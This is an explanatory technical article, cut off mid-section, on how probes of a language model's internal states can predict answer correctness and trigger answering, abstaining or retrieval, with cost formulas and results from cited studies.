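# Using a language model's internal states to decide when to answer, abstain or search

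## How a system chooses between answering, declining and searching

A language model will answer nearly any factual question, and it writes just as fluently when it never learned the fact in training. The system around the model therefore chooses among three actions. It can show the user the model's own answer. It can abstain, which means withholding the answer and either saying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. Or it can search for documents first and have the model answer with them in its input.

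Searching in this sense is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever (a search component) selects a few passages from an outside collection, the system adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from the enlarged prompt. The passages can supply facts that the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training) lack. They also take time and memory to process, and a poor passage can distract the model from an answer it would have got right. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without retrieval. The model did about equally well either way on many questions, but it answered a share too large to ignore correctly only with the documents. This is why researchers are interested in adaptive retrieval, which fetches documents only for the questions that seem to need them.

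To choose between answering, declining and searching, a system needs to estimate whether the model can answer the question unaided. It can base that estimate on the model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes in producing an answer.

### One question from prompt to answer

Given the question "Which river flows through Ljubljana?", the system first wraps it in a chat template, which adds fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model, a transformer, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. It has 1,024 numbers in the small model used in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) and 4,096 in the 32-layer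 model used in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how each layer adds to a token's hidden state. An attention step adds information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step adds the result of a computation on that token alone. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

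Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position of the prompt is the only one with access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers* gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on the full input.

Generation has two phases, which *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) calls prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until it produces a special token that marks the end.

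The prefill state is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that lets a small local model pass hard questions to a person, uses this definition and stresses that the state exists before the model has generated anything. For the Ljubljana question, the last prompt token is usually the final marker of the chat template, not the question mark. The model then writes "Ljubljanica", probably as several tokens, and the hidden state at the last of those tokens is the answer state. The answer state reflects both the question and the answer, while the prefill state reflects only the question, because one-way attention keeps later tokens from altering it.

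Many systems pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to "Ljubljanica" on one run and "Sava" on the next. Both runs have the same prefill state but different answer states. A score from the prefill state can therefore only estimate how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, while a score from the answer state can be used to assess the particular answer.

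### Four moments for reading uncertainty

The system can decide before it generates anything, by running prefill and reading the prefill state. At this point it has used very little compute and can still answer, decline or search. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations after the model had read a question but before it had generated a token, and used them to predict whether the answer would be correct. If the system decides to search, the results are added to the prompt and prefill has to run again on the longer text, which produces a new prefill state.

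A model can also learn to make the choice itself. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) describes a model that starts its output with a control token for either answering or retrieving. A plot of its hidden states at the last prompt token, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset, shows a separate cluster for each choice. This separation is expected, because the model computes the next token from the final hidden state at that position and could not reliably emit one of two tokens unless the states were distinguishable. The clusters confirm that the model has made its decision by the time it has processed the prompt, but they don't show whether the decision is good.

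Some systems monitor the text during generation to decide when to search. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of these methods. FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches if any token's probability falls below a set threshold, using the draft to build the query. DRAGIN combines token uncertainty with attention signals to estimate what information the model needs at that point.

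A system can also read hidden states while the model is still reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this 48 tokens into the reasoning of a model that runs text through the same layers repeatedly. Among 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, a classifier on the hidden states separated eventual successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.758 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The size of this gain is uncertain (its interval runs from 0.129 to 0.365) because only 45 of the responses were failures. The paper also reports that, across questions, the hidden states did not beat every predictor that used the visible text.

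A system can score a draft answer before the user sees it. The score can come from the answer state or from comparing several drafts. To compute semantic entropy, for example, the system samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Jia and colleagues use semantic entropy by default, and their system reads no hidden states.

Descriptions of these systems can be misleading about when they measure uncertainty. If a system samples several drafts and then decides to search, it is accurate to say that it measured uncertainty before answering the user, but the model had already generated several answers by then. To judge the timing, readers need to know what the model had generated when the system took its measurement.

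**After delivery.** Once the user has the answer, a score can only prompt a warning, a correction or a log entry. Post-hoc flagging, which scores a finished answer for likely error, can happen before or after delivery, and the calculation is the same either way. The system can replace a flagged answer with an abstention only if it withholds the answer until the check is done.

### How a probe learns to predict correctness

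A hidden state is a vector, not a probability, and people can't interpret it by looking at it. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier or regression model, to extract one property from it.

To train the probe, a researcher collects questions with known answers, has the model answer them, and labels each question 1 if the model got it right and 0 otherwise. The researcher pairs each label with the hidden state from the chosen position. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that this value is high for questions labelled 1 and low for the others. The language model itself need not change, and running the probe takes about one multiplication per number in the hidden state.

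Training a probe this way requires choosing its settings and defining what counts as success. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried every combination of layer, token position among the last markers of the chat template, and strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small), and selected among them by cross-validation. They defined success variously as a correct single answer generated without randomness, a correct majority vote over several sampled answers, or at least one correct answer among several. For some experiments they replaced the yes-or-no label with a success rate over repeated attempts, 50 per question for the smaller models and five for the largest. The same question can count as a success under one definition and a failure under another, so a probe's output is meaningful only for the model, answering method and marking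 scheme that produced its labels.

A probe might also succeed just by picking up on visible signs that a question is hard, such as obscure names or long wording. To check for this, researchers can compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a predictor that sees the question's words but none of the hidden states. Lugoloobi and colleagues used question length and a model built on word frequencies. Any improvement over such a baseline might reflect what this particular model knows.

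### What makes a score good enough to act on

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

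The halved scores would, however, be useless as probabilities because they would no longer be calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. Conversely, as Lin and colleagues point out, a predictor that always outputs the model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Developers can often repair calibration after training. Alkiek and colleagues use isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from the probe's raw scores to observed success rates on questions kept out of the training set. This can give two answers the same score but never reverses their order. Poor ranking is harder to fix, because remapping the scores cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones that the probe has mixed together.

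A system needs a trigger, which is a score with a threshold that sets off an action such as abstaining. A stricter threshold reduces errors but also reduces the number of questions answered. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the system answers all of them, its error rate is 40%. If it answers only the 50 with the highest scores and gets 45 right, the error rate falls to 10%, but the system withholds 15 answers that would have been correct.

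The trade-off between answering more inputs and making fewer errors was studied long before language models existed. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may refuse to classify an input. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, credit Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 as among the earliest on the subject. They supply the terms in use today: coverage, the share of inputs the system accepts, and risk, the average loss on those inputs. They also proved that, even for simple linear classifiers and noise-free data, there are distributions of inputs for which any learner that guarantees zero error has to reject everything.

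*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes three ways to set the trade-off between risk and coverage: penalising rejection, capping risk while maximising coverage, and setting a minimum coverage while minimising risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the risk cap to deep networks. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method looks for a selection rule that meets it with high probability while rejecting as few inputs as possible.

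### The price of each action

The choice is easiest to follow if each outcome has a numerical penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and *a* for abstaining. *Learning with Rejection* gives further medical tests, or transferring a caller to a customer representative, as examples of what the penalty for abstaining might represent. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer when 1 − *p* is at most *a*, or equivalently when *p* is at least 1 − *a*.

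This is Chow's rule, and its threshold depends on the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions, not on the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts much the same rule into a prompt, instructing the model to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds a stated number and otherwise to return "IDK". The rule is optimal when *p* is the true probability of being correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that Chow assumed fully known distributions. A probe only estimates *p*, so calibration matters here.

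The system can also search, which carries a penalty of *r* and gives the model a probability *q* of being right. The expected penalty for searching is *r* + 1 − *q*, which is the search penalty plus the probability that the answer is still wrong. The system should choose whichever of the three options has the lowest expected penalty. As an example, we can set *p* = 0.4, *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, and compare a question on which documents help a lot with one on which they barely help.

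| Action | Expected cost | If *q* = 0.8 | If *q* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 1 − *p* | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Abstain | *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Search, then answer | *r* + 1 − *q* | **0.30** | 0.65 |

With *q* = 0.8 the system should search. With *q* = 0.45 it should abstain, even if searching itself added no loss, because the expected loss would still be 0.55. The model's confidence is 0.4 in both columns. Low confidence is enough to rule out answering now, but the choice between searching and abstaining depends on *q*.

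In general, searching beats answering when the retrieval benefit, *q* − *p*, is greater than the search penalty, *r*. Searching beats abstaining when *q* is greater than 1 − *a* + *r*, which is 0.6 in the example. Searching can be better even when confidence is high: at *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.97, with the same penalties, the expected loss is 0.15 for answering and 0.13 for searching. A probe trained on the model's unaided answers estimates *p* but does not directly estimate *q*. Whether its output also tracks the retrieval benefit has to be tested.

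The penalties matter as much as the probabilities. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a software agent may act on a stored belief, verify it first or abstain. As the damage from acting on a false belief rises, the best decision shifts from acting to verifying to abstaining, even though the belief and its probability stay the same. The penalty for abstaining, *a*, can also vary. Lin and colleagues describe the case where the system abstains by handing the question to an expert who is sometimes wrong. In that case *a* includes the expert's chance of error, and handing over the question helps only when the expert is likely to do better.

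So far the system has had to answer after a search. Searching becomes more attractive if the system can still abstain at that point. Take the question with *q* = 0.45, and suppose that half of all searches find a good passage, which raises accuracy to 0.85, and half find nothing useful and leave it at 0.05. A system that can tell these apart answers after a good search and abstains after a bad one. Its expected loss is 0.1 for the search, plus 0.5 × 0.15 for wrong answers and 0.5 × 0.5 for abstentions. The total is 0.425, which is lower than the 0.5 for abstaining without a search. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) gives the general rule: information is worth acquiring when choosing the best action with it, rather than without it, lowers the expected loss by more than the penalty for acquiring it. To get this reduction, the system must measure its uncertainty again after the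 documents arrive.

Jia and colleagues built a system of this kind. It accepts the model's unaided answer if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise, it searches and accepts the new answer if its uncertainty is below a second threshold. If both checks fail, it abstains. They cap the error rate among delivered answers rather than assigning a penalty to each action. On a set of graded questions, they test many pairs of thresholds, keep those for which the data rule out an error rate above the cap, and choose the pair that answers the most questions. In repeated trials with two 3-billion-parameter models on the TriviaQA quiz dataset, the error rate exceeded the cap in fewer than 10% of the random splits, within their set tolerance. The guarantee holds for future questions that resemble the graded ones. By default, an answer counts as correct if its similarity score with the reference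 answer exceeds 0.7.

The system always searches before declining to answer. When no document could help, it searches and then declines, for a total penalty of *r* + *a*, or 0.6 with the values above, compared with 0.5 for declining immediately. An extension lets the operator limit how often the system searches overall, but to avoid individual wasted searches, the system would need to estimate *q* before searching.

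## Predicting a correct answer from the question alone

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic built an early predictor of whether a model will answer a question correctly, using only the question. They called its output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

To get training labels, the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times with random sampling. If 20 answers were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set, so the predictor learned to estimate how often the model would answer correctly. They then added a small output layer to the model, read it at the last token of the prompt, and trained the layer and the whole model together. Unlike training a probe, this changed the model's hidden states as well as the weights that read them.

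After training on TriviaQA alone, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached a P(IK) AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions it had not seen. It scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and only 0.624 on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. Adding arithmetic, Python and story-completion tasks to the training data raised the GSM8K score to 0.752, although the data still contained no GSM8K problems. On tasks outside its training data, the trivia-only predictor's calibration suffered more than its ranking, and on story completion it gave uniformly low probabilities.

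In one of their experiments, P(IK) for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, even though the predictor had trained only on questions without added text. A system could therefore compute P(IK) again after a search and decline to answer if the value is still low. However, when the researchers added hints to mathematics problems, hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the predictor. Hints copied from unrelated problems lowered the score.

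Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than what a particular model knows. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. They measured the scores but did not use them to trigger any action.

### A direction for correctness

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for a similar signal in six open models, without fine-tuning them, using about the simplest probe possible. They took the prefill state for each question and marked the answer the model gave without random sampling. They then averaged the prefill states of all the questions it got right, and separately those of all the questions it got wrong. The "correctness direction" is the difference between the two averages:

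*w* = *μ*(right) − *μ*(wrong)

A new question with hidden state *h* gets the score

score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. The score is positive if *h* lies closer to the "right" average and negative if it lies closer to the "wrong" one. It measures a distance along a line, so it is not a probability. Logistic regression would search for the weights that best separate the two groups, but this method only subtracts one average from another. The researchers chose it to test whether correctness lies along a single straight direction, not to get the best accuracy. It needs little data: 160 questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full training set of about 48,500.

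They chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions set aside for this purpose, trying every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. Early layers ranked questions poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. They used each model's best layer for all later tests.

They used TriviaQA, GSM8K and four datasets they built themselves. Three of these contain questions about which country a city is in (Cities), what year a person was born (Notable People) and which country won a given Olympic event (Medals). The fourth contains sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". For a text-only baseline, they used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers, then a logistic regression to predict from these whether the language model would be right. The table gives AUROCs after training on TriviaQA only, with layers counted from 0.

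| Model | Layer used | TriviaQA, text only | TriviaQA, direction | Cities, text only | Cities, direction | GSM8K, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.663 | 0.732 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.708 | 0.842 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.879 | 0.552 |
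| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.880 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.840 | 0.578 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text-only baseline beat the direction in five of the six models, and a second text-only baseline, built from decision trees, beat it in all six. A developer who has thousands of marked questions of the kind users will ask could therefore make better predictions from the question text than from this direction, although a probe of the hidden states with fitted weights might do as well as the text.

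The order reverses on new subjects. The direction beat the text-only baseline for every model on Cities and Notable People, and for all but Qwen on Medals, where the direction scored 0.586 and the baseline 0.622. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that the text-only classifier had learned patterns peculiar to TriviaQA, while the hidden states carry a signal of the model's own competence. The transfer suggests that the hidden states hold something more general than one dataset's patterns, but it doesn't establish that the signal is specific to the model. A hidden state might encode how famous a person or city is, which would predict the success of most models. Later studies used stricter text-only baselines to test this possibility.

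The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. These percentages were often little better than chance at predicting correct answers, with AUROCs around 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B on the factual sets. The one clear exception was Llama 3.3 70B on sums, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

A working system needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and thresholds transferred badly. For Ministral 8B on Cities, the direction from TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.840, but when the researchers also took the threshold from TriviaQA, the yes-or-no predictions were right only 50% of the time. With both the direction and the threshold from Cities, they were right 77% of the time. So before a system can use the direction in a new domain, someone has to grade a sample of answers from that domain and reset the threshold.

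Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt called for an answer in a fixed format. These questions scored very low along the direction, lower than those the models attempted and got wrong. The researchers conclude that the direction also captures confidence. The set-up partly explains the low scores, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing the averages and read the model's internal state at the position where it computes the first word of its reply. Even so, the scores separated refusals from failed attempts, although both were labelled as wrong answers.

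Individual cases also suggest that the score reflects familiarity. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B gave correctly, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. A. A. Milne also scored high, but the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. A system that used the score to decide when to answer would have shown the user that wrong year. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the score could be used to stop a model early or bring in a person, but they did not build a system that does this.

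### Why mathematics came out differently

The direction from TriviaQA was close to chance on GSM8K in every model. Lugoloobi and colleagues, who also read hidden states at the end of the prompt, report AUROCs between 0.629 and 0.784 on GSM8K. These results are compatible because the two groups trained their probes on different questions and had the models answer in different ways.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics problems. Most of their GSM8K scores come from probes trained on GSM8K itself, but probes trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, also reached 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for six of seven model settings. The exception was a small DeepSeek model, whose probe scored 0.515. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that performance depended on the training data. Their yes-or-no predictions on GSM8K were right 50% of the time with a direction and threshold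 from TriviaQA, and 65% to 67% of the time with both from GSM8K. The hidden states therefore carry some information about success on these problems that the TriviaQA direction doesn't capture.

The models also faced different tasks. The prompt in the trivia study showed three example problems, each followed only by a boxed number, so the models had to answer without writing out any working. They solved between 11% and 44% of the problems. The models in the mathematics study reasoned in writing and solved 76% to 95%. Predicting a correct answer therefore meant predicting whether a model could solve a problem without written working in the trivia study, and with it in the mathematics study.

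The P(IK) experiment helps to separate these two explanations. The model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, yet the predictor trained only on trivia scored just 0.624, and broader training raised this to 0.752. Training data therefore seems to matter a good deal even when the model can show its working. The trivia direction scored between 0.782 and 0.858 on simple sums, so the difficulty seems to come from problems that take several steps, not from numbers as such.

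Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 0.784 on GSM8K, compared with 0.568 for a predictor based on the problem's word frequencies. The gain was smaller on programming problems. For one 3-billion-parameter coding model, the probe scored 0.91 and word frequencies 0.86, while for a DeepSeek model word frequencies scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81.

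They also found that prediction got harder as models reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. Between low and high, its average accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC, averaged over three mathematics datasets, fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That average exaggerates the drop, because much of it came from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems of which the model failed only two at the high setting. On MATH alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. Nearly 3,000 problems from another competition, the AMC, provide better evidence of a decline, with the AUROC falling from 0.793 to 0.691.

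The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on how well students did. Probes predicted these human ratings much more accurately (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). This supports the concern that probes may be detecting general difficulty. However, the probes trained on model success predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, so they captured more than what students find hard.

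The study used its scores for routing, or choosing which of several models should answer. For each problem, the router picks the model with the highest *p* − *λc*, where *p* is the probe's estimate of success, *c* is the model's typical cost and *λ* sets how much cost matters. With five options on MATH, it reached 92.1% accuracy at an estimated cost of $12.56, which includes reading each problem with every model. Always using the strongest option gave 92.0% for about $40. The router never declined a problem or searched for documents.

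### Asking the model in a single pass

All of these predictors need marked answers for training. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, avoid the need for them with a prompt that tells the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a given question accurately. The system runs only prefill, so the model never writes the reply. It then takes the scores for the two words at the last token and converts them into a probability, P(Yes).

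Their full method, Internal Confidence, repeats this calculation at every layer and at the last several tokens by multiplying each hidden state by the matrix that normally produces next-token scores. It then takes a weighted average centred on the last layer and last token. The weight is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the number of steps from the centre, so a result one step away counts about 37% as much and a result two steps away about 2%. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.554 for plain P(Yes). Its average AUROC over two factual datasets and GSM8K was 0.598, 0.642 and 0.671 for models of 3.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

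These scores are modest, and the GSM8K results may have a simpler explanation. One baseline adds up how improbable each token of the question is according to the model. It doesn't involve asking the model about its abilities, and it tends to give longer questions higher scores because they have more tokens. On GSM8K, this baseline did about as well as Internal Confidence for the two larger models and clearly better for the smallest.

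The method's main advantage is speed. With the 14-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, Internal Confidence scored 0.719 and took 0.2 seconds per question, while the best method that first generates a draft answer scored 0.781 and took 12.4 seconds. On GSM8K, Internal Confidence scored 0.668 in 0.3 seconds, and the best draft-based method scored 0.685 in 25.1 seconds. These times leave out some extra processing that the method requires. Because the yes-or-no instruction comes before the question, the system would normally have to process the question again under an ordinary prompt before answering it.

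Although the scores require no training data, they were often poorly calibrated, so an operator still needs some marked questions to choose a good threshold. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the most informative layers were in the middle of the network, and the researchers used 100 marked questions to find them.

Chen and colleagues used the score to trigger a search. When Internal Confidence fell below a threshold, a 3.8-billion-parameter model received the web results that come with each TriviaQA question; otherwise it answered alone. At some thresholds, the system skipped some retrievals and was no less accurate than when it always retrieved. In a second test, low confidence sent the question to an 8-billion-parameter model. In the notation used earlier, both triggers use an estimate of *p* but not of *q*, the chance of success with documents.

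### Training an extra token for self-assessment

Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, instead train part of the model to assess itself. They argue that the prefill state is a poor guide to a question's difficulty because training shaped it for predicting the next token. Fine-tuning the whole model, as in the P(IK) work, might improve its self-assessment but would also change its answers.

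Their solution is to add one special token after the end of the prompt. It can attend to everything before it, and a small classifier reads its hidden state to predict success. They train it with an adapter, a set of small matrices that adjust the model's existing weights. If a layer normally turns hidden states *H* into *HW*, the adapted layer computes

*HW* + (*H*Δ*W*) ⊙ *M*

where Δ*W* is the learned adjustment and the mask *M* is 1 for the special token and 0 for every other token. The prompt's own hidden states stay exactly as they were. Before generation starts, the system discards the special token's stored values, so the model writes the same answer as it would have without the assessment.

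On a mixture of general-knowledge, professional and mathematics questions, an 8-billion-parameter model with this adapter predicted whether it would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.891. DeBERTa, a separate text classifier that sees only the prompt, scored 0.758. On HotpotQA, where the prompt contains several passages and the answer requires combining them, the model with the adapter scored 0.863 and DeBERTa scored 0.718. DeBERTa was at a disadvantage there because it reads at most 512 tokens and these prompts average about 1,500. When the researchers gave the model with the adapter only the first 512 tokens, it scored 0.778.

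Most of the improvement came simply from using the model's hidden states, not from the adapter. A classifier on the ordinary prefill state, the position that HARISSA's first check also uses, scored 0.871 on the mixed questions and 0.810 on HotpotQA. The adapter raised these scores by 0.020 and 0.053.

Another of their tests bears on whether this is self-knowledge. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a different, 1.7-billion-parameter model would answer correctly. It scored 0.838, compared with 0.842 for the smaller model predicting its own success. The scores are so close that much of the signal in the hidden states must concern the question or abilities that the two models share. Both models come from the same family, so the result doesn't rule out knowledge particular to that family.

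Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues used the score to send difficult prompts to a 32-billion-parameter model. At the same measured reliability, their router called the large model up to 50% less often than one based on DeBERTa, and 30% less often on average for the mixed questions. If the router keeps a question on the small model, that model continues from its existing prefill; otherwise, the large model starts from the beginning. Their reliability measure counts every answer from the large model as correct, so it overstates how often users would get a right answer.

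### Scoring the subject of a question

A predictor may not need the whole question. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) give the model only the name of a person, place or work, preceded by "This document describes". Their probe, KEEN, averages the hidden states at the last token of the name over three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. From this average, it predicts what share of common questions about that subject the model will answer correctly.

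KEEN was trained and tested on 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68. The correlation between Wikipedia page views and actual accuracy was only 0.25 to 0.32, so KEEN's predictions did not simply reflect this measure of fame. Its scores were also lower for subjects that more often drew hedged or "I don't know" answers from the models.

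Fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy on a subject without lowering its KEEN score. When Gottesman and Geva trained a model on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject, its accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 on average and its KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 of those subjects, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the score went from 0.46 to 0.49. They then copied hidden states from a middle layer to a point near the end of the network, skipping most of the later layers, and accuracy returned almost to its old level. The model still stored the knowledge, but the later layers were suppressing it. A trigger based on KEEN would have let the model answer these questions and get many of them wrong.

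Gottesman and Geva propose using the score to decide when to retrieve documents or abstain, but they did not test either use. Since the probe is given only a name, it produces the same score for every question about that subject. It might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it cannot predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

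## Recognising a name and declining to answer

Many chat models decline some questions without an added predictor of the kind described so far, because their developers fine-tuned them to admit when they lack information. These refusals depend partly on whether the model recognises the name of a person, film or city in the question. During prefill, the hidden states at a familiar name differ from those at an unfamiliar one, and altering these states can change whether the model declines.

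### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction learned in training, each *a* is the strength of that direction in this hidden state, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for every strength above zero, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction a feature and say it is active when its strength is above zero. Features often respond to one recognisable thing. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, and researchers then search among them for one that matches a concept.

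For that search, Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. They prompted the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to complete statements about each one, such as who directed a film. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They later repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

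They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. The reverse subtraction finds features for known names. To avoid choosing a feature that worked only for films, for example, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature with the highest such score.

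The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". As a check, the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of them in the smaller Gemma model and 76% in Llama, and the known-name feature on 6% and 13%. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs on 800 held-out names of 0.874 for the smaller Gemma model's known-name feature and 0.745 for its unknown-name feature.

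Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' strengths and the probability of each token in ordinary web text. They tested this because unfamiliar names also tend to be improbable sequences of tokens, so the features might have measured only how predictable the text is.

A film would count as known even if the model could give its director and genre but not its running time. Like KEEN, the features respond to the name alone, because at that point the model may not yet have processed what the question asks.

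### Turning the features up and down

To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

*x* ← *x* + *αd*

They added the vector at the last token of the name and at the template tokens that close the user's turn, with *α* large enough to make the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined almost all of them when the unknown-name feature was turned up. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In a separate test, they edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

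Steering changed individual answers as expected. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but turning up the known-name feature made it invent an answer. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it decline a question about a famous player. The response also depended on the amount of steering. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering, said it lacked the information at *α* = 200, and described him as a professional soccer player at *α* = 500.

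The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, where turning up the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning used a recognition signal the base model already had.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads move facts about a name from its last token to the end of the prompt. In the smaller Gemma model, these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even when the name was known, and turning up the known-name feature increased it. In the larger Gemma model, the best unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

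### A default tendency to decline

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built a copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward steps, and traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, these traces are hypotheses, which the researchers tested by changing the features in the original model.

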